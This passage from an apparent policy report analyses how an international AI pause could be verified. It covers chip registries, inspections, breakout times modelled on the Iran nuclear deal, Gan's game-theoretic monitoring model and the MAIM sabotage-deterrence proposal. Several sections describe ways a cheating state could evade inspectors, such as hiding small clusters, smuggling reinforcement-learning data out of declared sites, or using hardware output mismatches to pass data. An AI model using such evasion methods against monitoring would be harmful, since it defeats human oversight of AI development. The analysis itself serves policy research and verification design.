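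Scher and colleagues plan to register the biggest sites first, allowing one day to find clusters of more than 10,000 chips, 10 days for those above 1,000, 100 days for those above 100, and two years for the rest. They calculate that 1,000 chips would need about 12 days to reach the ceiling and 100 chips would need 117, so most clusters would come under supervision shortly before they could finish a forbidden run. This leaves almost no room for delay, and clusters above 10,000 chips could exceed the ceiling within about a day.

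The last column of the table shows a bigger problem for strict bans. Other countries could probably find the 80,000-chip facility needed for a secret year-long run of 10^27 FLOP. A year-long run of 10^24 FLOP would need only about 80 chips, and a facility of that size has no distinctive outward sign. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that clusters of only 16 chips are likely to be hard to find.

Missing such a small run might not matter much at first. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model from 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so a cheat who just exceeded the ceiling with similar methods would gain little not already public. Scher and colleagues chose a low ceiling partly to leave a margin of safety. If a dangerous model needed 10^26 FLOP, training it in a year would take 8,000 or more chips, which inspectors would have a fair chance of finding even if they missed a cluster of 80.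 That margin shrinks as better methods reduce the computation a dangerous model requires.

### Telling training from permitted use

A chip does much the same arithmetic when it trains a model as when it runs one for customers. With the methods of 2025, the clearest difference was in the traffic between chips. During training, thousands of chips constantly exchange updates to the model, whereas a chip running a model for customers mostly sends out text. Scher and colleagues suggest replacing fast network cables with slow ones, so that a data centre could run models but not train them efficiently.

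Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever worked, makes this less reliable. Much of the computing goes into the practice attempts, which look like ordinary use to an outside observer. A cheat could generate the attempts in a declared data centre, smuggle out the most useful ones, and do the rest of the training on a small hidden cluster. Slow cables would hinder this but might not prevent it. An undetected cluster would therefore also make the declared chips harder to control.

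Inspectors could check what an operator says its chips are doing by rerunning some of the work. The operator declares which model it is running, devices on the cables record the inputs and outputs, and a trusted computer runs a sample of the same inputs through the declared model. If the outputs match, the operator's account is probably true. But the same calculation can give slightly different results on different hardware. In early prototypes, about 1% of the output could differ without arousing suspicion, and a cheating operator could use that margin to pass data.

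None of this was a finished system by late 2026. Koopmanschap and Barten describe the available solutions as proposed but incomplete, and consider it an open question whether measurements from outside the chip would work for every chip that lacks built-in security. Scher and colleagues relied on a 2024 estimate that chip security strong enough for remote monitoring would take two to five years to develop, and a year later they knew of no significant progress. They therefore want inspectors to have continuous physical access to the chips at first.

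*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that governments don't need to wait for new technology. American and Chinese inspectors could work inside each other's AI companies and be allowed to read internal messages, code and records of chip use. Companies already keep detailed logs of experiments, and inspectors could use AI systems to search them. The commentary claims that these inspectors could enforce detailed rules, including a ban on autonomous AI research.

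That is plausible for work inside the inspected company, where many employees would know about a large forbidden project, but no pair of rival governments has tried it with AI companies. The logs also wouldn't show inspectors a project that the government was running elsewhere. To detect such projects, AI Frontiers proposes comparing chipmakers' sales records with declared chips, with satellite images and electricity data as a further check. It says the two countries could then count the chips confidently. Koopmanschap and Barten expect roughly one million chips to remain unaccounted for, which is a reason for doubt, although an agreement could require chipmakers to open records that Epoch AI has never seen.

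All these methods measure computation, which is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it. In a talk summarised in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), Scher acknowledged that benign AI is hard to distinguish from dangerous AI.

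The problem is worse if the danger lies in how someone uses a finished model. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to verify that nobody is training a new model than that an existing one is doing nothing dangerous. A model that searches its owner's software for flaws does almost the same work as one that searches a rival's. An inspector would have to read the instructions and results to tell the difference, and the owner might have good reasons to keep both secret. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues did not think existing models were obviously capable enough to advance AI research substantially on their own. A year later, the evidence IFP reviewed made this much less certain, so inspectors would now have more reason to monitor what models do as well as how companies train them.

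### Switching chips off

An inspector can check that a cluster is off by measuring its electricity supply, or by disconnecting and sealing it. The result doesn't depend on the operator's honesty about its code, and it still holds if someone invents a new training method. As a fallback, Scher and colleagues would require operators to power off any chips that inspectors cannot establish are doing only permitted work, and inspectors to keep checking that those chips stay off.

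Metering is harder because the operator can cheat by small amounts. Suppose a data centre with 10,000 chips may run existing models, and inspectors can account for 95% of its computing. The other 5% equals the output of 500 chips, which could perform 10^24 FLOP in about 58 days. To make that take more than a year, inspectors would have to account for all but about 0.8% of the computing. If the chips had to stay off, any noticeable power use would be a violation.

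Permanently destroying the chips would be more certain still, and a government that left the agreement would have to make new ones before it could train anything. Scher and colleagues considered this but judged that the benefit did not clearly justify the loss, because chips have many valuable uses and inspectors should be able to monitor them. Koopmanschap and Barten add that methods for verifying permitted work would make an agreement easier to adopt, because companies could carry on with that work. A government that would never agree to the shutdown might accept the limit, even though it is less certain.

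A ban on research is especially hard to verify, as Carlsmith warned. Scher and colleagues would forbid work on more efficient training methods, but a few people with ordinary computers can make progress on such methods without facilities that a satellite could detect. Their draft relies on interviews, protection for whistle-blowers, checks on where researchers work, and auditors inside certain organisations. They roughly estimate that the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, which makes monitoring easier. They expect determined intelligence agencies to notice large secret projects but are less confident about small ones.

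### What inspectors might learn

Inspections can fail because they reveal too much. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this is the main reason arms control is so rare. A country needs to see enough of its rival's activities to be confident that the rival is complying, but what it sees may also help it attack or overtake that rival. If any inspection thorough enough to verify compliance would also put the inspected country at too much risk, the two countries won't reach an agreement, even if both would prefer to stop competing.

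The trade-off looks severe for AI limits. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, inspectors approving a training run would see the code and all the data, which are among a company's most valuable secrets and could help a rival improve its own models. A register of data centres would also give a hostile government a list of targets. Scher and colleagues regard this partly as an advantage, because chips in a few known places are easier to disable if their owner breaks the agreement, but a government that feared an unprovoked attack would see it as a danger.

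The draft gives secrets some protection. Inspectors could review data at the site but could not take away storage devices, and there would be a record of everything they opened. Sensitive facilities could have more automated monitoring and fewer foreign visitors. But the technical body would pass everything it received to the American and Chinese governments, so these rules would protect secrets much less from the two largest rivals than from everyone else.

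Researchers have proposed ways to check compliance without revealing the model. In one approach, a developer publishes a short code calculated from the model at each stage of training. A computer that both sides trust then repeats part of the training and checks whether it produces the same code. This lets inspectors confirm that the declared training took place without seeing the model or its data. Aguirre's metered chips would also reduce the need for visits.

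These methods would ease the trade-off if they worked against a determined government. AI Frontiers reports that sceptics worry a state could extract secret keys from a chip or use a laser to alter its calculations. Both sides would also have to trust the computer that did the checking. Privacy-preserving tools may therefore be good enough to supervise companies long before rival governments would rely on them.

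AI Frontiers replies that secrecy is worth less than governments think. Employees move between companies and publish research, and foreign intelligence agencies can bribe staff or break into networks. If a rival can steal most of the secrets anyway, letting its inspectors see them reveals little more. This is a reasonable point about today's commercial companies, but theft is slow, incomplete and risky, whereas an inspector would have reliable access every day. The argument is also less convincing for military projects, which governments protect much more carefully.

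A shutdown would expose fewer commercial secrets. Inspectors confirming that a cluster has no power would learn its location and rough size, but they would not need to see its code or data. They would still have to search for hidden chips, and the most suspicious places might be military bases and intelligence agencies. Scher and colleagues would allow less intrusive inspections at such sites, as long as inspectors could still rule out dangerous AI work, but acknowledge that other countries might consider these exceptions unfair. The exceptions would also make these sites an obvious place for a government to cheat.

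## How much warning would a breakout give?

Finding a violation helps only if other governments still have time to stop it. Negotiators can provide that time by choosing limits that slow a breakout. The best-known attempt is the 2015 nuclear deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions.

### One year of warning in the Iran deal

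Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that a bomb needs. Centrifuges raise the share to a few per cent for most power reactors and about 90% for weapons. Iran's breakout time was the time it would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, an amount analysts usually put at 25 kilograms. Breakout time depended on the number and quality of Iran's centrifuges, and on how much uranium it had already enriched and to what level.

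In 2013 Iran was two to three months from that point, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020). Iran had more than 10,000 centrifuges running and about 200 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to 20%. That gas greatly shortened the breakout time, because enriching uranium to 20% takes about 90% of the effort of enriching it to 90%.

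American negotiators had instructions to lengthen the breakout time to one year and keep it there for a decade or more, according to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020). They could trade one limit against another, for example by allowing more uranium but fewer centrifuges. The final deal limited Iran to enriching uranium with 5,060 first-generation centrifuges for 10 years. For 15 years, Iran could hold no more than 300 kilograms of uranium gas, enriched to at most 3.67%. American officials estimated that these limits raised the breakout time to about 12 months.

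The Washington Institute treated breakout time as the time needed to detect a violation plus the time needed to act on it. If inspectors took two months to notice a breakout and governments took four more to agree on a response, a 12-month breakout time would leave six months for the response to work. In 2013, Iran's breakout time was about two months, so it would have had the material for a bomb at about the time inspectors noticed.

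The 12-month figure had several weaknesses. It was apparently based on Iran using its declared sites, although the Congressional Research Service thought Iran was more likely to use secret ones. Defense One expected a breakout at secret sites alone to take much longer, but inspectors might also notice it much later. The deal left the dismantled centrifuges in storage, and Harvard's Belfer Center found it plausible that Iran could reinstall them all within 45 days. The deal's limits also loosened on a schedule, and the Institute for Science and International Security (2016) estimated that the breakout time would fall to four months by the 13th year.

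Iran would still have had to turn the uranium into a weapon, which former American officials thought could take about another year. A dangerous AI model may involve no such delay, because its owner could start using it as soon as training finished.

The United States withdrew from the deal in May 2018, while Iran was still complying, and reimposed sanctions. From 2019 Iran openly exceeded one limit after another and notified the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in advance. By June 2020 estimates of its breakout time ranged from three to six months. By March 2022 the American government's estimate was as little as one week, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), and in May 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency thought it was probably less than a week. There is no public evidence that Iran built a bomb in those three years. Breakout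 time measures what a country could do, and a government may stay close to a weapon without deciding to build one.

Returning to the old limits would not have restored the full year, because Iran had learned from running more advanced centrifuges. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and in February 2026 they began another war with Iran. Iran has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites, and in November 2026 the IAEA still could not verify the location of 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Outsiders cannot calculate Iran's breakout time with any confidence without knowing where that uranium is.

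A complete ban on enrichment might not have given much more warning. A blog post, *Coming Up Short*, estimated that removing all of Iran's centrifuges and enriched uranium would add only about two months to the warning time under limits like those of 2015, for a total of six or seven months. The calculation is rough and assumes that Iran would still have centrifuges on hand when it broke out. If that assumption is right, a ban adds little warning because so much latent capability survives it.

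### Setting an AI limit by breakout time

In September 2026, a proposal for pausing frontier AI borrowed the design of the Iran deal. Governments would estimate how long a skilled, well-funded team would need to get from the permitted level of AI capability to a gravely dangerous one, and set the permitted level low enough to make that time acceptable. AI would count as gravely dangerous if it could improve itself without human help or help someone carry out a biological attack.

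The proposal aims for a breakout time of two to three years. One year might be enough for governments to respond, but any estimate for AI could be badly wrong. If the true figure turned out to be a third of the estimate, a three-year target would still leave a year to act, while a one-year target would leave only four months, which might be too short.

The proposal's main claim is that a higher permitted level shortens the warning more than it seems to. AI models help researchers build better models, so going from 80% to 100% of the dangerous level should take less time than going from 60% to 80%. Uranium enrichment also gets easier as it proceeds, since most of the work of reaching weapons-grade comes before 20% enrichment. But a better AI model could speed up every later step, which enriched uranium doesn't do for the centrifuges.

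As in the Iran deal, negotiators could trade one limit against another. They might allow a stronger model if each holder had fewer chips, or a weaker model with more chips. The limits could also change if, for example, someone leaked a much more efficient training method. The supervising authority could then order companies to delete the strongest permitted model.

The target would be hard to reach by deleting models alone. The proposal estimates that fully autonomous self-improvement is one to two years away at the current pace, and that the best open-weight models are six to eight months behind the best closed ones. If companies deleted every closed model stronger than the open-weight ones, the breakout time would grow to between a year and a half and two years and eight months. A secret project would move more slowly than the whole industry does now, especially if it had few chips, so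 chip limits could add the remaining time needed. All these figures are personal guesses, and the breakout time is much less certain for AI than for uranium.

### Gan's model of a pause

Even if a breakout would take a long time, governments may not watch closely enough to use that time, and they may not agree to pay for the monitoring. *Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), models both problems.

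Two countries pause AI development once AI can automate the engineering work of building AI. The leader is six months ahead. Both countries stop improving their models but continue safety research. They also keep building data centres, so their computing power doubles every six months.

**How long the follower needs to catch up.** If the follower cheats, it improves through its own research and by learning from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows down as the gap narrows. If the follower's own research adds *a* a month, diffusion closes a share *δ* of the gap a month, and the gap starts at *G*, the follower catches up with a halted leader in

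(1/*δ*) × ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) months.

This simple formula holds the follower's research speed constant. In the full model, that speed can grow, and diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month. A six-month lead then takes 12 months to close. Gan chose the parameters to produce those two figures. Both come from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind Plan A, a proposal for a five-year pause.

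The response window shrinks as the pause continues. This window, *w*, is the time a follower that starts cheating needs to catch up, minus the time the leader needs to restart its own programme. The baseline sets the restart time to zero. After two years of the pause, each country has 16 times as much computing power. Gan assumes diminishing returns, so research is four times as fast. The follower then needs only 5.74 months to catch up, although the visible gap between the two countries hasn't changed.

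**What each government gains.** There are four possible payoffs:

- *C*, cooperation, if both countries pause
- *T*, breakout, if a country advances and its rival doesn't respond in time
- *R*, the race, if both advance
- *S*, waiting, if a country stays paused while its rival advances

Gan assumes that *T* is the largest payoff, followed by *C*, *R* and *S*. Without monitoring, this ordering creates a prisoner's dilemma rather than Carlsmith's stag hunt, so both countries would advance.

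For the baseline, survival is worth 1 to each country and full control of the outcome is worth another 4, which the two share equally if they both pause or both race. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if neither country advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. The payoffs are therefore:

- *C* = 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5
- *T* = 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2
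- *R* = 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0
- *S* = 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

**How much monitoring it takes to deter cheating.** Let *m* be the rate at which monitoring would uncover a secret programme, in findings per month. The chance of a finding within the window is 1 − e^(−*mw*). If there is one, the other country restarts and the cheat gets *R*. Otherwise the cheat gets *T*. Complying is at least as good as cheating if

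*m* ≥ ln((*T* − *R*)/(*C* − *R*)) / *w*.

In the baseline, the logarithm is ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. With a 12-month window, *m* must be at least 0.0319. At that minimum, the chance of catching a breakout in time is 32%.

Before monitoring is counted, an agreement gives each country a payoff *C* − *R* = 1.5 higher than a race would. Each unit of *m* lowers that payoff by 27, so neither country will accept more than (*C* − *R*)/27 = 0.0556 findings per month. That is enough to deter cheating only if the window is at least 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months.

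| Month of the pause | Follower's window (months) | Findings per month needed | Cost to each country (must not exceed 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 1.80 |

The window falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9. More monitoring could still deter cheating after that, but each country would lose more from the monitoring than it gains from the agreement.

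### What moves the date

| Change to the baseline | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never possible |
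| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| The countries are equal, and a six-month lead is decisive | Never possible |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |

Cheaper monitoring helps more than any other change in the table. At half the cost, cooperation lasts until month 31.8, when a cheater would no longer have time to catch up before the planned 36-month pause ended. A leader that takes two months to restart loses eight months of cooperation, and governments that had to consult allies or rebuild research teams could easily take longer.

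Agreements between near-equals are harder. A follower that is six months behind but has the leader's computing power can catch up in 4.4 months, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Halving the cost of monitoring would make an agreement possible even then. Gan's baseline follower does only as much of its own research as 1.7% of the leader's computing power would support. Epoch AI attributes more than 5% of the world's frontier AI chips to China, so a real follower might well catch up faster than the baseline.

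If the countries have equally good models, a country that cheats moves ahead immediately. Gan asks how big a lead it needs before the other country can no longer recover. Nobody knows the answer for AI. Cooperation is never possible if a six-month lead is enough, and lasts about a year if the lead must be 12 months.

Shared safety research helps because it makes a successful pause safer without making a breakout more attractive. In Gan's example, it cuts the chance of catastrophe under cooperation from 10% to 6.8%. That raises *C* to about 2.6, and a window of 5.44 months is then enough. Inspectors would also have to check the safety research, but cooperation would still last longer than in the baseline if this raised the cost of monitoring by less than 27%.

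### Would a government restart the race?

Deterrence in the model depends on a government being willing to race if it discovers that its rival has cheated. In the baseline, the government would race, because racing is worth 1.0 to it and waiting is worth 0.6. But racing also makes a catastrophe more likely, so a government might prefer to let its rival win.

The AI Futures Project's scenario is much more dangerous than Gan's baseline, with an 80% chance of catastrophe if both countries race. At that level of risk, the leader would rather wait than race, so the follower has no reason to fear discovery and no amount of monitoring will deter it. Safety research gradually makes a race less dangerous, and after 6.1 months the leader's threat to race becomes credible. Cooperation is possible only from then until month 10.4.

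Gan also tries a version in which a race carries a 28% risk. The threat to restart is credible from the beginning, but avoiding the race is worth so little that the countries become unwilling to pay for monitoring almost immediately. In this model, cooperation works best when governments think a race is dangerous enough to justify paying for monitoring, but not so dangerous that they would refuse to join one.

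### How much to trust the dates

Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring, and says there is no evidence on which to base the values placed on survival and control. The model's figure of month 18.9 is therefore an illustration rather than a forecast. The model is more useful for showing which changes help or hurt.

Even when the model predicts cooperation, it predicts little protection against a breakout. At the minimum level of monitoring, an attempted breakout has a 68% chance of succeeding. Governments comply because the gamble isn't worth it, even though they would probably succeed. If both countries paid the most they were willing to at the start of the pause, a breakout would still succeed about 51% of the time. Reducing that to 10% would take about 0.19 findings per month and cost each country 5.2, more than three times what the agreement is worth to it. A government that feared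 a single successful breakout above all else would find this protection inadequate.

Racing also remains an equilibrium. If each country expects the other to advance, both will, even after they have agreed to monitoring. The model assumes that every finding is true and public, so it doesn't cover false alarms. It also doesn't count the secrets that inspectors might learn as a drawback of monitoring, though Coe and Vaynman consider that risk the main obstacle to arms control.

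Gan also assumes that a country has lost its position once its rival overtakes it, which makes breakouts look more dangerous than they may be. In the main example, a leader that waited the full 36 months would fall behind temporarily but still be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The follower's breakout isn't decisive if only that final goal matters, but it is if a temporary lead is enough to disable the leader's programme.

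### Training with less computation

Gan's clock runs because both countries keep adding computing power. A limit on training computation also becomes less effective over time, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computation.

Estimates vary widely for how quickly the computation needed to reach a given level of AI performance falls. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study that found it falling by a factor of two to six a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives a central estimate of a factor of six a year, with a range from one (no improvement) to 50.

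Ho and colleagues placed 179 models on a single capability scale, using results from 38 benchmarks. They estimated how much extra computation raises capability by comparing models within three families of Meta's Llama models, since the models in each family used the same training methods but different amounts of computation. Multiplying computation by e (about 2.7) added 0.168 units on average. Among the best models, capability rose by 0.297 units a year beyond what extra computation could explain. To gain that much without better methods, a developer would have needed about six times as much computation (e^(0.297/0.168)). The wide range comes mostly from differences between the three families.

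Some estimates are higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between two and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates about 20, despite its title, with a range from two to 200.

The table shows how three years of improving methods would affect a fixed ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, if methods improve equally for small and large training runs. The last column gives the number of chips that could match one of today's 10^26 FLOP runs within a year, assuming the same chip performance as in the earlier inspection examples.

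| Yearly fall in computation needed | What a legal 10^24 FLOP run could match after three years (FLOP with today's methods) | Chips needed to match today's 10^26 FLOP run in a year |
|---|---|---|
| No fall | 10^24 | 8,000 |
| 3 times | 2.7 × 10^25 | About 300 |
| 6 times | 2.2 × 10^26 | About 37 |
| 10 times | 10^27 | 8 |

The largest training runs had probably exceeded 10^26 FLOP by early 2026. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold a year, a compute ceiling that looks very strict now would permit models comparable to recent frontier ones within three years. The same decline could let a cheat match today's 10^26 FLOP run with a cluster far too small for outsiders to find.

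If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, governments would have to lower the ceiling to 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP after three years to keep the permitted capability constant. If it grows sixfold each year, they would have to lower it to 4.6 × 10^21 FLOP. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty doesn't require approval for training runs that small.

### Can governments stop the clock?

In Gan's model, the window shrinks only because computing power grows. If the countries stopped adding chips, the window would stop shrinking. It would also start out longer, because a cheat's computing power wouldn't grow during the breakout either. Just halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens its initial catch-up time from 12 months to 13.3.

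Better methods could undo much of the effect of halting chip production. Computing power in the model grows fourfold each year. If leaked or secret research made each chip four times as useful every year, effective computing power would keep growing at roughly the old rate even with no new chips. If computing power kept growing fourfold and methods also improved threefold a year, the combined growth would be twelvefold, doubling every 3.3 months. That is close to the three-month doubling time at which Gan's date moves forward to month 10.9.

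A halt on chips might also slow progress in methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the benefits of some innovations grow with the size of the training run. At a performance level comparable to an early 10^15 FLOP run, the innovations it tested together cut the compute needed by a factor of about eight. Extrapolated to 10^23 FLOP, the saving exceeds a factor of 20,000, according to Epoch AI, and most of it comes from two changes in how developers design and train models. Some of the apparent progress in methods may therefore have come from bigger training runs, and that part would slow if runs stopped growing. Researchers also need large experiments to find out which ideas work, because many look good at small scale and then fail at larger scale.

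This evidence is suggestive but weak. The experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, so the result for large models depends on extrapolating by a factor of 100,000. Epoch AI also notes that models improved in a recent year when training computation grew little, probably because developers had better data. A ceiling on computation would do less to stop that kind of progress, and a ban on research would be hard to verify.

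Lowering the ceiling on training computation would add time, but that time would run out unless governments also slowed the improvement in training methods. A ceiling ten times lower adds about 25 months if the computation needed to reach a given capability falls threefold a year, and about 15 months if it falls sixfold. Choosing Scher and colleagues' ceiling of 10^24 FLOP instead of Aguirre's 10^27 would add 6.3 or 3.9 years at those same rates. The added time applies only to models not yet trained.

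A lower level may also slow a breakout, because a cheat would have only weaker models to distil. In an early example that Epoch AI describes, a distilled model kept 97% of the larger one's capabilities with 3% of the computation. If strong models remain in use, a cheat can also get research help from them.

The advantage of stopping early could be large for automated AI research. Gan assumes that AI makes research with the same computing power ten times as fast by the end of the modelled period as at the beginning. A country that broke out from the starting point and worked at full speed would need about 18 months, with about 15 of those spent on the first half of the distance. A country that broke out from halfway would need only about three months. The difference would be smaller if AI helps its own development less than Gan assumes.

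The Iran deal's limits were set to expire after 10 or 15 years. An AI agreement would probably have to lower its ceiling every year instead to keep the same amount of warning, which would repeatedly force companies to give up kinds of training they had been allowed to do. As alternatives, Gan suggests requiring faster detection as the pause goes on or scheduling an earlier restart.

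## Can threats of sabotage hold rivals below a dangerous level?

In Gan's model, a government that catches its rival cheating restarts its own programme and races. It could instead try to sabotage the rival's programme. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a theory of deterrence based on that option. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research group, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was head of the AI data company Scale AI at the time.

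### How MAIM would work

A government with sole control of superintelligence might design weapons that no rival could counter, and might find a way to disarm its rivals' nuclear forces. If it lost control of the system, everyone would be in danger. Other governments would feel threatened either way, so Hendrycks and colleagues expect them to sabotage the project before it is finished. A government that foresees the sabotage has less reason to start the project.

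The threat is meant to deter a state from trying to dominate the others, not from developing AI in general. The clearest trigger is what Hendrycks calls an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems carry out fully automated AI research. Governments would respond on an escalation ladder, starting low to give the other government a chance to back down. They would begin with espionage to learn how far a project had got, and could then secretly degrade its training runs, openly attack its data centres with cyberweapons, or bomb them. At the top of the ladder, they would threaten targets unrelated to AI.

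Threats of sabotage don't require a treaty, because each government can spy and prepare attacks by itself. They would hold AI below whatever level a rival refuses to tolerate. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a short version of the argument for general readers, predicted that MAIM would become "the default regime". It argued that great powers already have the motive and the means, since frontier data centres are large and AI companies' security is poor.

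There is little evidence so far that governments think this way. In April 2025, MIRI asked in *Refining MAIM* why nobody was yet seeing threats or sabotage, apart from export controls. Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organisation, finds in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that American officials assume they can stay ahead, while Chinese experts expect a gradual competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model.

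Hendrycks and his co-authors don't expect the default to stay stable on its own. They want governments to tell each other what would trigger each step on the ladder, build data centres far from cities and eventually allow inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that governments should avoid protecting AI projects in ways that look like preparation for a breakout. They think minimal forms of MAIM need no new treaty, but more stable forms include verification and enforcement. Those more stable forms would look much like an inspected limit with sabotage as the penalty.

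MAIM also differs from nuclear deterrence, despite the similar name. Nuclear powers deter an attack by threatening to retaliate after it, whereas under MAIM a government attacks first to stop a project it fears. Hendrycks and Khoja compare such attacks with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

### Where to draw the line

The threat works only if a government knows what would provoke an attack. In *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis argues that MAIM's main weakness is the lack of a clear line that rivals can monitor. A line drawn at fully automated research comes very late. A company might be legally using AI to write software one month and soon afterwards be able to build a cyberweapon against a nuclear arsenal. Companies also hand research tasks to AI gradually, so a rival may never see a single step that justifies an attack.

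Drawing the line earlier, at the capabilities that make automated research possible, would restrict a lot of ordinary commercial work, because a model that improves at programming probably improves at AI research too. The line would also be hard to monitor. Developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they can add abilities after training. A foreign government would have to judge from a distance whether a project had crossed the line.

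Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't need exact lines. American generals have suggested, without giving a threshold, that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has taken down the US power grid. Courts routinely apply vague standards like "reasonable". Regular talks could make the limits clearer, and a small act of sabotage could serve as a warning if talks failed.

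The power grid is a favourable example, though, because vague threats probably work better against obvious acts. A government that blacks out a country knows it has attacked, and so does everyone else, but a company that automates another tenth of its research may not think it is doing anything hostile.

A ban offers a clearer line. Abecassis would draw it earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or at the gathering of enough of them in data centres for frontier AI, so that deterrence would prevent advanced AI from being developed at all. Governments could monitor these activities much more easily, but they would have to give up some of AI's benefits. A managed ceiling keeps those benefits and leaves a legal industry working just below the forbidden level. A lower ceiling would make misjudgments less harmful, because there would be more time to correct them.

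### Seeing a breakout in time

A government also has to find out what its rival is doing. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that spies can do this well enough. They can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may matter as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American policymakers in January 2025 with a model that had cost far less to develop than its American competitors. Development is also spread over many companies and sites, and either side may try to make its progress look slower than it is.

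Arnold adds that spying can make matters worse, since an agent who can check on a rival's project can also steal from it. He thinks spying is easier for China because American companies guard their secrets poorly, while leading Chinese firms have close ties to a government that watches its own people much more intensively. If he is right, the United States would be the less informed side and would have to rely more on guesswork.

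A state that misses a real breakout could let a rival win, but one that misreads a harmless project could start a war. Arnold imagines the United States seeing China stockpile chips for a national cloud service and mistaking this for a race to superintelligence.

When dangerous projects are rare, even good intelligence could produce mostly false alarms, so clear evidence matters a great deal. As an invented example, suppose a country has 20 large AI projects, one of which is a bid for dominance. If foreign analysts recognise that one 90% of the time and wrongly flag each of the others 10% of the time, they will flag 2.8 projects on average, and about two-thirds of their alarms will be false. If a ban made legal and illegal activity easier to tell apart, and so cut the error rate on harmless projects to 1%, only about 17% of alarms would be false.

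Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence, not MAIM. Without MAIM, they argue, governments would face the same uncertainty and have no agreed escalation ladder to slow them down. They also say most projections put the time from fully automated research to superintelligence at months or years, which is long enough to act. Arnold worries that it could happen much faster, perhaps within days. Nobody has observed such a transition, so neither side can settle this with data.

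Their reply is convincing if the alternative is an uncontrolled race, but less so if the alternative is an agreement, because inspectors could supply much of the missing information without anyone threatening an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that threats will persuade rivals to open their projects to inspection. Abecassis calls this circular, since a government can't credibly threaten to punish what it can't see. Hendrycks and Khoja would start with espionage and add inspections later. That could work if the espionage is already good, but Arnold disputes that it is.

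### Can sabotage stop a project?

The MIRI essay argues that sabotage would delay a project without stopping it. Developers watch training runs closely and save copies, so they can return to the last good version. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. AI chips vary in type and belong to different organisations, and an owner who notices an attack can turn off the power. In war games that Abecassis has taken part in or seen, American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, but he had not seen even physical attacks halt AI development. He admits this is a small sample.

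Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raise similar doubts in a RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. In his later essay, Mazarr says that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

Hendrycks and Khoja are thinking of disabling one leading project, which is clearly easier than disabling a country's whole AI industry. Frontier development depends on billions of dollars' worth of equipment in buildings so large and hot that owners can't easily put them underground. It also depends on chip supply chains that Hendrycks and Khoja think a powerful state could block for months or years. But the target country's government could move the work to other data centres, and the country's other AI companies would still have chips and trained staff.

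Whether sabotage has to work every time depends on what else the target stands to lose. Rehman and colleagues argue that a state which gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys, so it may as well try. Suppose success is worth 1 to a government and mutual restraint is worth 0.5. If sabotage stops the project for good, the government gets 0.5 minus some further loss *c*. If *q* is the chance that sabotage works, trying is worth

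(1 − *q*) × 1 + *q* × (0.5 − *c*).

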